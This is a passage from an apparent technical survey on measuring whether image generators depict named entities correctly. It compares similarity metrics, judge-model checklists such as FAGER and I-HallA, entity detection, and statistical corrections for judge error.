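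Another example suggests that the similarity score and the judges' ratings reflect different things. For Palazzo Grassi in Venice, FLUX's picture from the caption alone scored 57.23 for similarity, and the judges rated it 4, 3 and 4. Stable Diffusion 3.5's picture, made with a summary, scored 18 points higher, at 75.75, but the judges rated it 3, 3 and 4.

Similarity scores can also conflict. For FLUX's paintings, Ozaki and colleagues compared summaries that the language model Qwen3 wrote with and without a length limit. CLIP similarity was higher with the limit (63.9 against 56.8), but DINO similarity was higher without it (36.9 against 33.8). There is no way to know which score was right without human ratings, and the team left a human study for future work because of its cost.

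The judge models in the TextTIGER paper rated pictures higher when the method was used, but they gave quite different ratings to the same pictures. For PixArt's pictures from captions alone, the average entity rating was 2.22 from Gemma 3, 1.18 from Qwen2.5-VL and 1.73 from Phi-4. With summaries by Qwen3, the averages were 3.62, 2.64 and 3.22. Changing the judge therefore shifted the average by up to about a point, while the method raised it by about one and a half.

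The comparison may also be biased. Because judge models often lack information about an entity, Ozaki and colleagues gave them a short description of it and a reference image. If that description resembled the summary in the generator's prompt, a generated image could score well by matching the text while missing details that only the reference image shows.

### Training on lookalikes

*RefVNLI* (2025) presents a metric that learned specifically to distinguish similar things. It takes a reference image, a prompt and a generated picture, and produces one score for whether the picture follows the prompt and another for whether it shows the same subject as the reference. Researchers at Google and Ben-Gurion University made its training data from three sources:

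1. Video frames showing the same subject. A dog seen in two frames from one scene makes a positive example, even if it has turned around or the light has changed.
2. Frames showing different subjects of the same kind. Another dog makes a negative example.
3. Altered photographs. A program erases 30 to 50 percent of an object, such as a bag, and fills the gap with something else. The altered bag makes a negative example and the original a positive one.

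The first source teaches the model to ignore viewpoint, and the other two teach it to notice identity. The training set also pairs pictures with correct and incorrect captions, including captions with a single changed detail. The researchers used all 1.2 million examples to retrain PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

To compare metrics, they converted human ratings into yes-or-no labels and computed each metric's AUROC. They used only the landmarks from *KITTEN*, because raters of a flower or a dish judge its kind, not a particular specimen. A landmark counted as correct if most raters gave it at least 4 and its average rating was also at least 4.

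| Metric | Follows the prompt | Right landmark |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.2 | 80.1 |
| DINO | – | 85.4 |
| Crop-IR | – | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o judge from DreamBench++ | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| PaliGemma, trained for each task separately | 94.5 | 87.5 |
| RefVNLI | 97.0 | 82.2 |

DINO here is the original 2021 network, not DINOv2. Crop-IR also compares embeddings. Its name refers to cropping and instance retrieval, the task of finding other pictures of the same object.

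RefVNLI was the best at checking whether an image matched the prompt but worse than Crop-IR and the GPT-4o judge at checking whether it showed the right landmark, and those differences were statistically significant. *RefVNLI* offers two explanations. The training data contained no landmarks, and a model that learned to reject small changes may be too strict with a building that has many details. Training on lookalikes seems to help only if they include the kind of entity being judged.

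The high figures for landmarks may also be easier to achieve than they look. Only one of the seven generators in the table above, Instruct-Imagen, had an average faithfulness above 4 for landmarks, so many of the "right" pictures probably came from it. Its pictures tend to follow photographs closely, and photographs of a landmark often show it from the same few angles, so a metric could get some credit for recognising a typical photograph. The test also included no deliberate lookalikes such as Korniakt Palace, because the wrong pictures were whatever the generators happened to produce.

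### Faces, rare species and pairs of subjects

A specialised recogniser can be a worse metric than a general one if the generated pictures differ from those it was trained on. *RefVNLI* tested ArcFace, a face-recognition network, on the pictures of people in DreamBench++, a collection of human ratings of pictures made from a reference image. ArcFace's AUROC was 61.0, not far above the 50 of guessing, compared with 87.7 for CLIP, 86.0 for the RefVNLI metric, 85.6 for Crop-IR and 78.0 for DINO. Some pictures in the collection are cartoonish or pixelated, which may have made ArcFace less accurate because it was built for real faces. The raters may also have considered hair, build and clothes, which ArcFace doesn't measure.

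Results on rare entities are more encouraging for reference images. *RefVNLI* used a collection called ImageRAG, whose prompts include lesser-known dishes and animals identified by their scientific names. People compared two pictures and chose the better one in each respect. The figures show how often each metric agreed with them, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Metric | Follows the prompt | Depicts the entity well |
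|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 47.4% | – |
| VQAScore | 52.3% | – |
| SigLIP | 74.8% | – |
| GPT-4o judge from DreamBench++ | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Crop-IR | – | 86.4% |
| CLIP, picture and reference | – | 91.3% |
| DINO | – | 91.4% |
| RefVNLI | 87.2% | 95.5% |

CLIPScore and VQAScore, which use only the entity's name, scored at or barely above chance, while the metrics that compared the picture with a reference did well. The two columns measure different things, so these results don't prove that the photographs made the difference, but we would expect them if the names were rare in the scoring models' training data. A general judge with a reference isn't always enough. Judgments about the entity from VIEScore, another method based on GPT-4o, matched people's only 65.4 percent of the time.

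These prompts name species and dishes, so any good example counts as correct. CLIP can probably spot the wrong kind of animal more easily than it can tell two palaces apart. This may be why it did so much better here than on the landmarks in *KITTEN*, although agreement on pairs and correlation with ratings aren't directly comparable.

Images with more than one specific subject are even harder to judge. On pictures meant to include two subjects from reference images, DINO's AUROC was 50.0, the same as guessing, while Crop-IR reached 56.8 and RefVNLI 62.7. Each picture's score was the lower of its two subject scores, so a metric had to judge both subjects correctly. A prompt for Bandinelli Palace and Korniakt Palace side by side would be difficult for the same reason, and the generator might also swap their features.

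RefVNLI accepts only one reference image, so it can't use photographs taken from several sides. It also struggles when the reference and the generated picture have different styles, or when the prompt asks for a change to the subject's colour or shape. About 42 percent of the prompts in *KITTEN* ask for a different style or material. An impressionist painting of Bandinelli Palace should differ from a photograph in colour and texture, but it should still have the right number of storeys and windows in the right places.

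## Can the facts that identify an entity be made into a checklist?

Given a list of a building's features, such as its number of storeys, a judge model can check each one, just as it checks the atoms of a prompt. Writing the list is the hard part, because the prompt supplies only a small part of it.

A prompt *states* some facts, such as the number in "three dogs", and *implies* others that a correct picture must also show. "A molecule of methane" implies one carbon atom with four hydrogen atoms around it, and "Bandinelli Palace" implies a particular arrangement of windows.

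*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generated images match facts stated in their prompts. The prompts cover 27 kinds of failure, such as wrong counts, swapped colours and misspelt lettering. For each prompt, a language model writes a question suited to that kind of failure, such as "How many dogs are in this image?" A vision-language model answers the question from the image without seeing the prompt, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. When Hayes and colleagues showed the vision-language model the prompt, it became more likely to confirm that the image was right.

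FineGRAIN's verdicts agreed with people's 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for VQAScore, which counted a picture as correct above a score of 0.9. But people judged only about a third of all the pictures successful, so a program that rejected every picture would have agreed with them about 67 percent of the time. (This comparison is rough, because Hayes and colleagues filtered out some prompts that were too easy or too hard.)

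*Knowledge Visualization* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of fact to find out why a generator fails. It has two prompts for each textbook figure, a brief one that leaves most facts implied and a detailed one that states them. A generator that does well only on the detailed prompts can draw the content but lacks the knowledge to fill in the implied facts.

### Questions from textbooks

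*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) tests implied facts with a metric called I-HallA. Its 200 prompts come from textbooks, half on science and half on history. For each prompt, GPT-4o receives a correct picture, usually the textbook's own figure, and a wrong picture generated by DALL-E 3, and explains what is right or wrong in each. It then uses the explanations to write five multiple-choice questions, which ten people check and correct. A new picture's score is the share of these questions that GPT-4o answers correctly by looking at it.

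The methane prompt shows how I-HallA differs from TIFA. TIFA's questions are whether there is a molecule in the picture and whether the thing shown is an atom, a molecule, an ion or a compound, so a picture of the wrong molecule passes both. I-HallA's questions are which atom is at the centre and how many hydrogen atoms surround it.

The correct pictures scored 0.856 on science and 0.873 on history, compared with 0.661 and 0.666 for DALL-E 3. Four versions of Stable Diffusion scored lower still. The gap is probably larger than in ordinary use, because the collection contains the worst of ten pictures each generator made for each prompt.

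The correct pictures should have scored close to 1, especially since GPT-4o had already seen them while explaining the facts, but they failed about one question in seven. Only 52 percent of the correct science pictures and 53 percent of the history ones passed all five questions. With InstructBLIP, an older and weaker judge, the correct history pictures scored 0.594, lower than the pictures from all five generators.

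I-HallA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those of 53 people who answered the same questions. But the comparison covered only ten pictures, four of them correct and six chosen for being badly wrong, so a metric could do well just by separating the two groups.

Spelling out the implied facts in the prompt doesn't always help the generator. Lim, Choi and Shim had GPT-4o rewrite "A molecule of water" several times, until the prompt gave the number of atoms, their colours and the angle between them, but DALL-E 3 still drew the molecule incorrectly.

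### A photograph and four criteria

*T2I-FactualBench* gives the judge a reference image and four fixed criteria. The benchmark covers 1,600 concepts, including animals, plants, landmarks, products, people and dishes. Each concept must have fewer than four narrower terms in BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary. This rule excludes "dog", which covers many breeds, but allows "basset hound".

The 3,000 prompts have three levels:

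| Level | Prompts | What the picture must show |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | 1,600 | the concept alone, as in "An image of" followed by its name |
| One concept, instantiated | 600 | the concept in a given action, state or setting, such as a basset hound chasing a ball |
| Several concepts | 800 | two or more concepts together, at the right relative size, in given states or interacting |

At every level, GPT-4o compares each concept with its reference image and gives a 1 or 0 each for shape, colour, texture and feature details. The average is the concept's score. Separate questions check the action or setting, and how well several concepts fit together.

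The score matched human ratings more closely when it used the reference image. On 300 pictures that people had rated, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.568 with the reference image and 0.442 without it. TIFA's correlation was 0.354, and the correlation for DINO similarity to the reference image was 0.277.

To test how much the specific names matter, the benchmark's researchers took 100 prompts from the hardest level and replaced each name with a general word, such as "dog" for "basset hound". Stable Diffusion 3.5's concept score rose from 65.0 to 85.3, and Flux's from 55.3 to 84.3. Part of the increase may come from easier scoring, since a picture of almost any dog counts as a "dog".

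Stable Diffusion 3.5 also scored higher when drawing several concepts together (68.9) than when drawing one alone (46.2). The language model that wrote the combined prompts had favoured well-known concepts. When the researchers counted only the concepts that appear at the hardest level, the score for drawing one alone was 76.2. An average score for entities therefore depends heavily on how famous they are.

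The criteria are the same for every landmark, so a picture of Korniakt Palace might pass on colour and texture, and perhaps on shape. The carving and decoration that distinguish it from Bandinelli Palace all fall under one criterion, feature details, where the judge is weakest. In a sample of 50 cases where GPT-4o and people disagreed about a concept, 57 percent involved feature details.

### How FAGER writes a checklist

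Lim, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *FAGER*, write a separate checklist for each prompt. It contains only facts that a picture can show and that someone can verify. For a water molecule these include two hydrogen atoms, one oxygen atom and a bent shape. Colouring the oxygen red is only a convention, so a picture that uses another colour shouldn't lose marks. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model, reads the prompt and proposes facts that a correct picture must show.
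2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, lists what it can see in a reference image, such as colours, shapes and distinctive parts.
3. GPT-5.4-mini compares the two lists. It adds missing facts that help to identify the subject, and removes those that are unnecessary, invisible or mere convention.
4. GPT-5.4-mini turns each remaining fact into a short question whose correct answer is yes.
5. Qwen3-VL-8B looks at the generated picture and answers each question with yes, no or unknown, which count as 1, 0 and 0.5. The score is the average.

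Lim, Ham and colleagues illustrate three levels of facts with the prompt "the Statue of Liberty in 1890". Level 1 covers the main subject and the scene, level 2 the parts and properties that identify the subject, and level 3 the fine details. In 1890 the statue was still copper-brown, because its green coating hadn't formed yet.

Suppose the checklist has the six questions below. The table shows how three pictures would score if the statue were too far away for anyone to read the tablet.

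| Level | Question | Generated, copper-brown | Generated, green | Real photograph from 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a statue like the Statue of Liberty? | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Is it copper-brown? | yes | no | unknown |
| 2 | Does the raised right hand hold a torch? | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Does the left hand hold a tablet? | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Does the crown have seven spikes? | yes | yes | yes |
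| 3 | Does the tablet read "JULY IV MDCCLXXVI"? | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| | Score | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The real photograph is black and white, so it scores lower than the copper-brown picture. The green statue scores only a sixth of a point lower than the copper-brown one, although its green colour is the only thing that makes it wrong for 1890.

FAGER also uses the score to decide what to do with a picture. If the level 1 questions score below 20 out of 100, it skips the remaining questions and has the generator make a new picture. If the overall score is above 95, it keeps the picture. Otherwise, it sends the picture to an editing model with an instruction such as "change the statue color to copper-brown".

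This raised the score of Flux's pictures of culture-specific subjects from 60.19 to 89.40, slightly above the 86.53 of Nano Banana Pro, a stronger generator. But the same checklist was used both to correct the pictures and to score them, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### The Factual A/B test

No one has a true score for how factual a picture is, so Lim, Ham and colleagues test their metric on pairs of images for the same prompt, one real and one generated. The metric passes if it scores the real image at least as high as the generated one.

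The table shows the share of pairs each metric passed. The two I-HallA sets use the DALL-E 3 pictures from that collection, and FLUX.2-dev generated the pictures for the other sets.

| Set | Pairs | VQAScore | FineGRAIN | FAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-HallA, science | 99 | 37% | 56% | 73% |
| I-HallA, history | 99 | 53% | 72% | 83% |
| Amazon products | 50 | 38% | 68% | 82% |
| Culture-specific subjects | 30 | 47% | 83% | 97% |
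| Single concepts from T2I-FactualBench | 100 | 37% | 76% | 87% |

FAGER did best on all five sets. VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, scored the generated image above the real photograph more than half the time on four of them. A plausible reason is that a generated image is made to fit the prompt, while a real photograph may show the subject less plainly.

The test is easier than it looks because a tie counts as a pass. A metric that gave every image the same score would pass every time. One that gave each image 0 or 1 at random, with equal odds, would pass 75 percent of pairs, since it fails only when the real image gets 0 and the generated one gets 1. FAGER passed 73 percent of the science pairs. Its scores take more than two values, so it ties less often than random 0s and 1s would, but Lim, Ham and colleagues don't report how many of its passes were ties. VQAScore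 is a probability and hardly ever ties, so random scores of that kind would pass only about 50 percent of pairs.

Lim, Ham and colleagues count ties as passes because a generated picture can also be correct. In their example of a school bus's stop sign, both images scored 1.00. That rule makes sense for the FLUX.2 pictures, but ten people had picked the DALL-E 3 pictures in I-HallA for being wrong, so a tie on those pairs is a mistake.

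The real image also seems to have an unfair advantage. *FAGER* describes one reference image per prompt and mentions no second photograph, so the image used to help write the checklist is apparently also the one being scored. The checklist may then include incidental details of that photograph, although step 3 should remove many of them. Errors can also carry over. If Qwen3-VL-8B mistakes a grey wall for a blue one in step 2, it will probably make the same mistake in step 5 and give the photograph a point.

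A program that only measured similarity to the reference photograph would pass every pair in such a test, because the photograph is identical to itself. VQAScore and FineGRAIN had no reference image, so some of FAGER's lead may come from the photograph and not from the checklist. A fairer test would use one photograph to create the checklist and score a different one, much as *KITTEN* uses separate sets.

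Still, the advantage didn't guarantee that a real photograph would pass. For a prompt about Berlin's Alexanderplatz station, one checklist question was whether the visible station name included the word "Alexanderplatz". The real photograph didn't show the name clearly and scored 0.75, while the generated picture scored 1.00. The fact was correct, but a real photograph of a place doesn't have to show every fact that identifies it.

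A small human study gives some independent support. Five annotators rated ten pairs of product images and ten pairs of culture-specific ones. FAGER matched their preferences on 8 product pairs and 9 culture-specific pairs, and FineGRAIN on 4 and 8. With so few pairs, only the difference on products is large enough to suggest much.

### Judges that see what they expect

The correct answer to every FAGER question is yes, so a judge that tends to say yes will give high scores to wrong pictures. The risk may be greatest for famous subjects, because a judge that recognises the Statue of Liberty could answer from memory that the crown has seven spikes without counting them. *Agentic Retoucher for Text To Image Generation* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a model judged a portrait with six fingers plausible even when the hand was highlighted. FAGER tells its judge to use only what is visible,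 but the judge may still rely on memory.

*KnowVis* uses one of the better judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and each question comes with notes on the relevant facts and where to look. On 480 pictures, its answers matched people's for 94.5 percent of the questions, but it caught only 80 percent of the errors that people found. FAGER uses a much smaller model, so it may miss more errors.

### Checklist or photograph?

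A similarity score needs photographs of the entity from several sides. FAGER can work with one, and written sources can add facts that the photograph doesn't show, such as the number of windows at the back. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) similarly takes attributes and relations from text, and appearance, proportion and layout from images. But a language model may have almost no information about a townhouse in Lviv, so the facts it generates could be invented, or so general that they fit any Renaissance building.

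A checklist can allow for changes in an entity's appearance. Similarity to a modern photograph would favour a green Statue of Liberty over a copper-brown one, even if the prompt asks for the statue in 1890, whereas a checklist needs only one line changed. If the prompt asks for a palace made of glass, the checker can likewise drop the question about stone and keep those about windows. This works only if the language model knows about the change. If a little-known building was repainted last year, the model probably won't know, and a photograph taken before then will show the old colour.

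A checklist can penalize a correct picture for its viewpoint. FAGER reduces this problem by giving half credit when the answer is "unknown", but doesn't remove it. Suppose a checklist for Bandinelli Palace has ten questions about the façade. A correct picture from the side that shows four of the features and hides six scores (4 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.7. A front view of the wrong building, Korniakt Palace, also scores 0.7 if it shares seven of the ten features. Leaving out the unknown answers would raise the correct picture's score to 1, but it would do the same for a picture that shows one matching window and hides the rest in fog.

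Some features are also hard to put into words. One I-HallA prompt asks for "comb-pattern pottery" from 8000 BCE, and several generators drew pots with patterns that fit the phrase but looked quite unlike the real ones. A question such as "Are the windows framed with carved stone?" could fail in the same way, because the answer may be yes for both palaces. A judge could instead compare the carving in the generated image with a photograph, and use the checklist for features it can count or name.

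## What would an entity-level metric have to measure?

A metric needs a list of things to check before it can use a detector, a photograph or a checklist. For "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace", the list is obviously the peacock and the palace. Many captions are harder because they name things that nobody expects to see in the picture.

### Which names should the picture show?

News captions are useful for studying this. In *ANCHOR*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Huang and Lee (2024) started with captions from 1.8 million news photographs, discarded about 95 percent as unsuitable, and tested image generators on captions from the rest. The larger part of their collection, 72,692 captions, leaves out those tagged as naming a person, place, organisation or work of art, because they wanted to test whether generators interpret the sentences correctly without also having to draw particular faces.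 A few other names remain, such as the Galaxy Note 5, a phone, and 401 Jewett Avenue, the address of a burning house.

The smaller part has 7,516 photographs of 48 people who are often in the news. A program linked each name to a Wikipedia page, since a caption may call David Beckham "Beckham" or "David". A face-recognition program then checked that the person was in the news photograph by comparing it with the one on Wikipedia.

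That last step is necessary because a caption can name someone whose face isn't in the picture. *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning* (Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens, 2023) reports that over 56 percent of the examples in two large news collections have both a face and a name, and about 32 percent have neither. The remaining 12 percent or so have only one of the two.

The table sorts some of the names in *ANCHOR*'s captions by whether a correct picture would have to show them.

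| Name | Role in the caption | Should the picture show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | awards a medal | yes |
| Medal of Honor | the medal he awards | yes, if it is large enough to make out |
| SEAL Team 6 | the recipient's unit | no, since nothing about the person need reveal it |
| Boris Johnson | gives a thumbs up | yes |
| Tower Bridge | where the Olympic rings hang | yes |
| London | the city Johnson is mayor of | no, although the bridge happens to be there |
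| Clinton, Iowa | the town where Hillary Clinton meets voters in a school | no, since the school could be anywhere |

A workable rule is to include a name if an informed viewer could tell from a correct picture whether the thing named is there. By this rule, the list includes Bandinelli Palace but not the merchant it is named after. Including too many names lowers the scores of correct pictures. A perfect picture of Obama awarding the medal would score at most two thirds if the metric also looked for SEAL Team 6.

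A language model could do this sorting, but it will sometimes confuse the town of Clinton with the person. In a fixed benchmark, people can correct the list once for each prompt and reuse it for every generator.

*ANCHOR* also gives a reason to score named entities separately from everything else. Given captions about famous people, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew better faces than the researchers' own version, but it left out other objects and sometimes drew the same person more than once. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that existing metrics penalised a distorted face more than a missing object, and called for metrics that separate the two. The version published two years later (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Huang and Lee, 2026) still listed prompts with several subjects among the persistent failures.

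### Finding each entity before judging it

The next step is to find each entity on the list, so that the rest of the picture doesn't affect the judgement of it. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EntityBench*, do this for generated video. Their benchmark has 140 scripts with 2,491 shots, and each script lists the characters, objects and locations that should appear in every shot. The check has three steps:

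1. An open-vocabulary detector searches the shot for each listed entity, using a written description as the query.
2. CLIP compares the region found with the description, and the program records the entity as present, weak or absent.
3. A judge model compares the cropped region with the description, using criteria that depend on the type of entity. For a character these are face, hair, clothing and build, and for an object they are shape, colour and texture, proportions and details.

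Presence and fidelity therefore get separate scores. The table gives the results for characters, with a general measure of image quality for comparison. EntityMem is the researchers' own system.

| Video generator | Characters present | Fidelity of characters | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityMem | 0.967 | 0.740 | 66.00 |
| HoloCine | 0.882 | 0.349 | 49.97 |
| StoryMem | 0.849 | 0.452 | 56.41 |
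| CineTrans | 0.796 | 0.327 | 68.57 |

HoloCine includes the requested characters more often than StoryMem does, but draws them less accurately. CineTrans has the best image quality and the lowest scores for both presence and fidelity. A single average would hide these differences.

The method needs some changes for real buildings. *EntityBench* compares each crop with a description, which could fit many faces or façades, so a metric for Bandinelli Palace needs photographs as well. The detector's query should be broad, such as "old building". *EntityBench* also doesn't compare its main results with human ratings, so it is a better guide to the procedure than to the accuracy to expect.

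He and colleagues also measure whether a character looks the same from shot to shot, which raises a problem that applies to single pictures too. A generator that drew the same wrong face every time would look consistent. They therefore count consistency only where the character matched its description, and give every other appearance a zero. If a generator drew a character correctly in 2 shots out of 10, and those 2 had a consistency of 0.9, its score would be 0.18, compared with 0.9 if the failures were left out.

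This rule can change the conclusion. When the judge model decided whether a character was recognisably the same across shots, EntityMem scored 0.406 and StoryMem 0.226. But when He and colleagues compared the systems episode by episode, using only episodes where both had a score, the judge's character ratings were practically tied. Much of EntityMem's lead probably came from drawing the right character more often. StoryMem had the higher DINOv2 similarity, at 0.792 against 0.737. A metric should therefore report how many pictures passed the earlier step along with any score computed on them.

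### One record for each picture

Once the program has found the peacock and the building, it can record their presence, identity and binding. It gets presence from the detector and identity from the crop. It has to check binding in the whole picture, because a crop of the building can't show whether the peacock is in front of it.

A yes-or-no question such as "Is this Bandinelli Palace?" biases the judge toward yes. It is safer to show the judge the crop with unlabelled photographs of several buildings, including Bandinelli Palace from different sides and the buildings most easily mistaken for it, and ask which building matches. The judge can also answer "none of these" or "cannot tell".

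With a careful judge, the records for the running example would look like this. The last two pictures are new.

| Picture | Peacock | Building | Peacock in front | Which building? | Unwanted extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | Bandinelli Palace | none |
| Bandinelli Palace, no peacock | no | yes | – | Bandinelli Palace | none |
| Peacock behind Bandinelli Palace | yes | yes | no | Bandinelli Palace | none |
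| Peacock in front of a generic palace | yes | yes | yes | none of these | none |
| Peacock in front of Korniakt Palace | yes | yes | yes | Korniakt Palace | none |
| Peacock in front of a palace in thick fog | yes | yes | yes | cannot tell | none |
| Peacock in front of two copies of Bandinelli Palace | yes | yes | yes | Bandinelli Palace | second copy |

The record also separates the two lookalikes, which helps a developer because "Korniakt Palace" suggests that the generator has confused two real buildings, while "none of these" suggests that it has not learned what the requested building looks like.

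The metric needs to report unclear pictures separately from right and wrong ones. Suppose 60 pictures out of 100 show the right palace, 25 show another and 15 are unclear. The metric can report a range of 60 to 75 percent. If it gave half credit for unclear pictures, as FAGER does for questions it can't answer, a generator that hid every building in fog would get 50 percent. A range would instead run from 0 to 100 percent, showing the reader that something was wrong.

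### Precision and recall

The unwanted extras are a question of precision. Researchers who write programs to caption news photographs have a ready-made way to score both missing and surplus names. Hu, Chen and Jin (2021), in *ICECAP*, compare the set of names in a machine-written caption with the set in the newspaper's own. Precision is the share of the machine's names that are also in the newspaper's caption, and recall is the share of the newspaper's names that the machine included. The F1 score combines them:

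F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An entity-level metric would compare the entities the prompt requires with the entities the picture recognisably shows. If a prompt names Bandinelli Palace and Korniakt Palace, and the picture shows Bandinelli Palace and the Eiffel Tower, precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2.

A combined score such as F1 can hide whether a system gets names wrong or leaves them out. Qu and colleagues report precision and recall separately for news captions. On one collection, their larger model had a precision of 24.3 and a recall of 25.5, while an earlier system, JoGANIC, had 26.9 and 22.1. Their F1 scores are nearly the same, at 24.9 and 24.3, although JoGANIC gets fewer names wrong and leaves more out.

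*ICECAP* counts two names as equal only if they are spelled identically, so "Beckham" and "David Beckham" don't match. Its F1 also ignores context, which is why Hu, Chen and Jin call it an optimistic measure. A caption that names the right people but confuses who did what still gets a perfect score. For images, the check on binding has to catch the same kind of error, such as a peacock in front of Korniakt Palace when the prompt put it in front of Bandinelli Palace, even if both buildings are present.

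Precision is harder to apply to pictures than to captions, because a real photograph of Bandinelli Palace probably shows neighbouring houses that the prompt doesn't mention. Counting those houses as errors would lower the score of an accurate image. A fairer rule would count only extras that contradict the prompt, such as a duplicate of the palace, something the prompt excludes, or a landmark from another city.

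### Names written in the picture

Some prompts ask for lettering, such as a street sign or a newspaper headline, and then the name itself has to be legible. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, measure this on generated screenshots and documents. Their program takes the key items from each prompt, runs text-recognition software on the picture, and computes the share of the items it finds:

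hit rate = items found in the picture / items in the prompt

The hit rate was 70.0 percent for GPT-Image-2, 62.8 percent for Seedream-5-Lite, 57.4 percent for Nano-Banana-2 and 41.8 percent for Qwen-Image-2. The items include percentages, sums of money and drug dosages as well as proper names, so these figures don't measure how often the names alone were right. A miss may also be caused by an error in the recognition software.

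The hit rate is a form of recall, so extra text doesn't lower it. A fake news page with every required name and ten invented ones would score 100 percent.

Legible names can also mislead the identity check. If the prompt asks for Bandinelli Palace and the generator draws Korniakt Palace with a plaque reading "Bandinelli Palace", the hit rate is perfect even though the building is wrong, and a judge model may rely on the plaque. The program should blank out lettering before the line-up and score it separately when the prompt asks for it.

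### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even with a line-up, the judge will sometimes be wrong. Two numbers describe its mistakes. *Sensitivity* (se) is the share of correct pictures that it passes, and *specificity* (sp) is the share of wrong pictures that it fails. If the true share of correct pictures is t, the observed pass rate q is:

q = se × t + (1 − sp) × (1 − t)

This is the earlier formula for GenEval's scores, with separate error rates for correct and wrong pictures. Solving for t gives:

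t = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Statisticians have used this correction since 1978, originally for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

If q = 0.75, se = 0.80 and sp = 0.95 (invented values), then t = 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 933 would then be correct. The judge would pass 80 percent of those, about 747, and 5 percent of the 67 wrong ones, about 3, for a total of 750, or 75 percent.

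The correction fixes the average but not the judge's verdicts on individual pictures. In this example the judge fails 250 pictures, about 187 of which are correct, so a developer who looked through the failures to see what the generator does badly would mostly see correct pictures.

As with GenEval, the direction of the error depends on the generator. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge overestimates a generator's accuracy if fewer than 75 percent of the generator's answers are correct, and underestimates it if more than 75 percent are.

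To measure se and sp, people have to label a sample of pictures that the judge has also labelled. If they label 100 correct and 100 wrong pictures in the example above, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.84 to 1. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity, because so few of the pictures being scored are wrong that the specificity has little effect. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing how many pictures of each kind to label to make the interval as narrow as possible.

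*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need se and sp. People label a random sample of the generator's pictures, and the program subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the overall pass rate. If people pass 186 of 200 pictures and the judge passes 150 of the same 200, the judge's pass rate is 18 points too low, so an overall pass rate of 75 percent is corrected to 93 percent.

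*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) builds on this method. It warns that ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores show differences that don't exist. It requires at least 15 labelled items, but with only 15, the corrected figure in this example could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every generator

Measuring se and sp once and reusing them for every generator would save a lot of work, but it is valid only if the judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the picture is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption with judge models that graded two language models' answers to exam questions. It compared values of se + sp − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For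 biology questions, one judge's value was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3.

The formula divides by this value, so small values magnify errors in the pass rate. At 0.75, a one-point error becomes 1.3 points after correction, and at 0.09 it becomes about 11. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one.

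The correction can fail on GenEval's image scores. With se and sp both set to 0.80, it raises Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's score from 75.4 to 92.3 percent, close to the 93.1 percent that people gave it. But it raises Qwen-Image's score from 81.4 to 102.3 percent, which is impossible. People gave that model 92.4 percent.

Because of benchmark drift, developers have to measure se and sp again for each new image model. They also have to measure them separately for rare entities. A judge that easily rejects a bad Eiffel Tower may accept almost any old façade as Bandinelli Palace. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 for famous buildings and 0.40 for obscure ones, its sensitivity is 0.80 for both, and the generator draws only 20 percent of obscure buildings correctly. Then:

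- The judge passes 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80, or 64 percent.
- Correcting with the specificity for famous buildings gives 0.59 / 0.75, or 79 percent.
- Correcting with the right specificity gives 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 percent.

The wrong correction makes the result worse than no correction. Even the right one is unreliable here because it multiplies any error in the pass rate by five. Improving the judge or adding reference photographs therefore helps more than improving the statistics.

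Both methods treat the human labels as the truth. If the labellers have never seen Bandinelli Palace, the correction will reproduce their mistakes, so they need photographs of it too.

### Reporting the results

Readers need more than one summary of the records. The share of pictures that are right in every respect measures how often a user gets what the prompt asked for. The shares for presence, binding and identity show where the other pictures went wrong. When the judge gives probabilities, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean is a compromise between the two kinds of summary.

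Per-entity results are useful to somebody who needs pictures of one particular building, but they require many pictures of each entity. If 12 of 20 pictures of Bandinelli Palace are correct, the true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. Grouping entities by popularity, for example by Wikipedia page views, gives steadier numbers.

Results also have to be broken down by entity popularity, because the overall average depends on the benchmark's mix of famous and obscure entities. Suppose a generator gets 95 percent of famous entities right and 20 percent of obscure ones. It averages 87.5 percent on a benchmark where nine-tenths of the entities are famous and 57.5 percent on one where half are, so averages from benchmarks with different mixes can't be compared directly.

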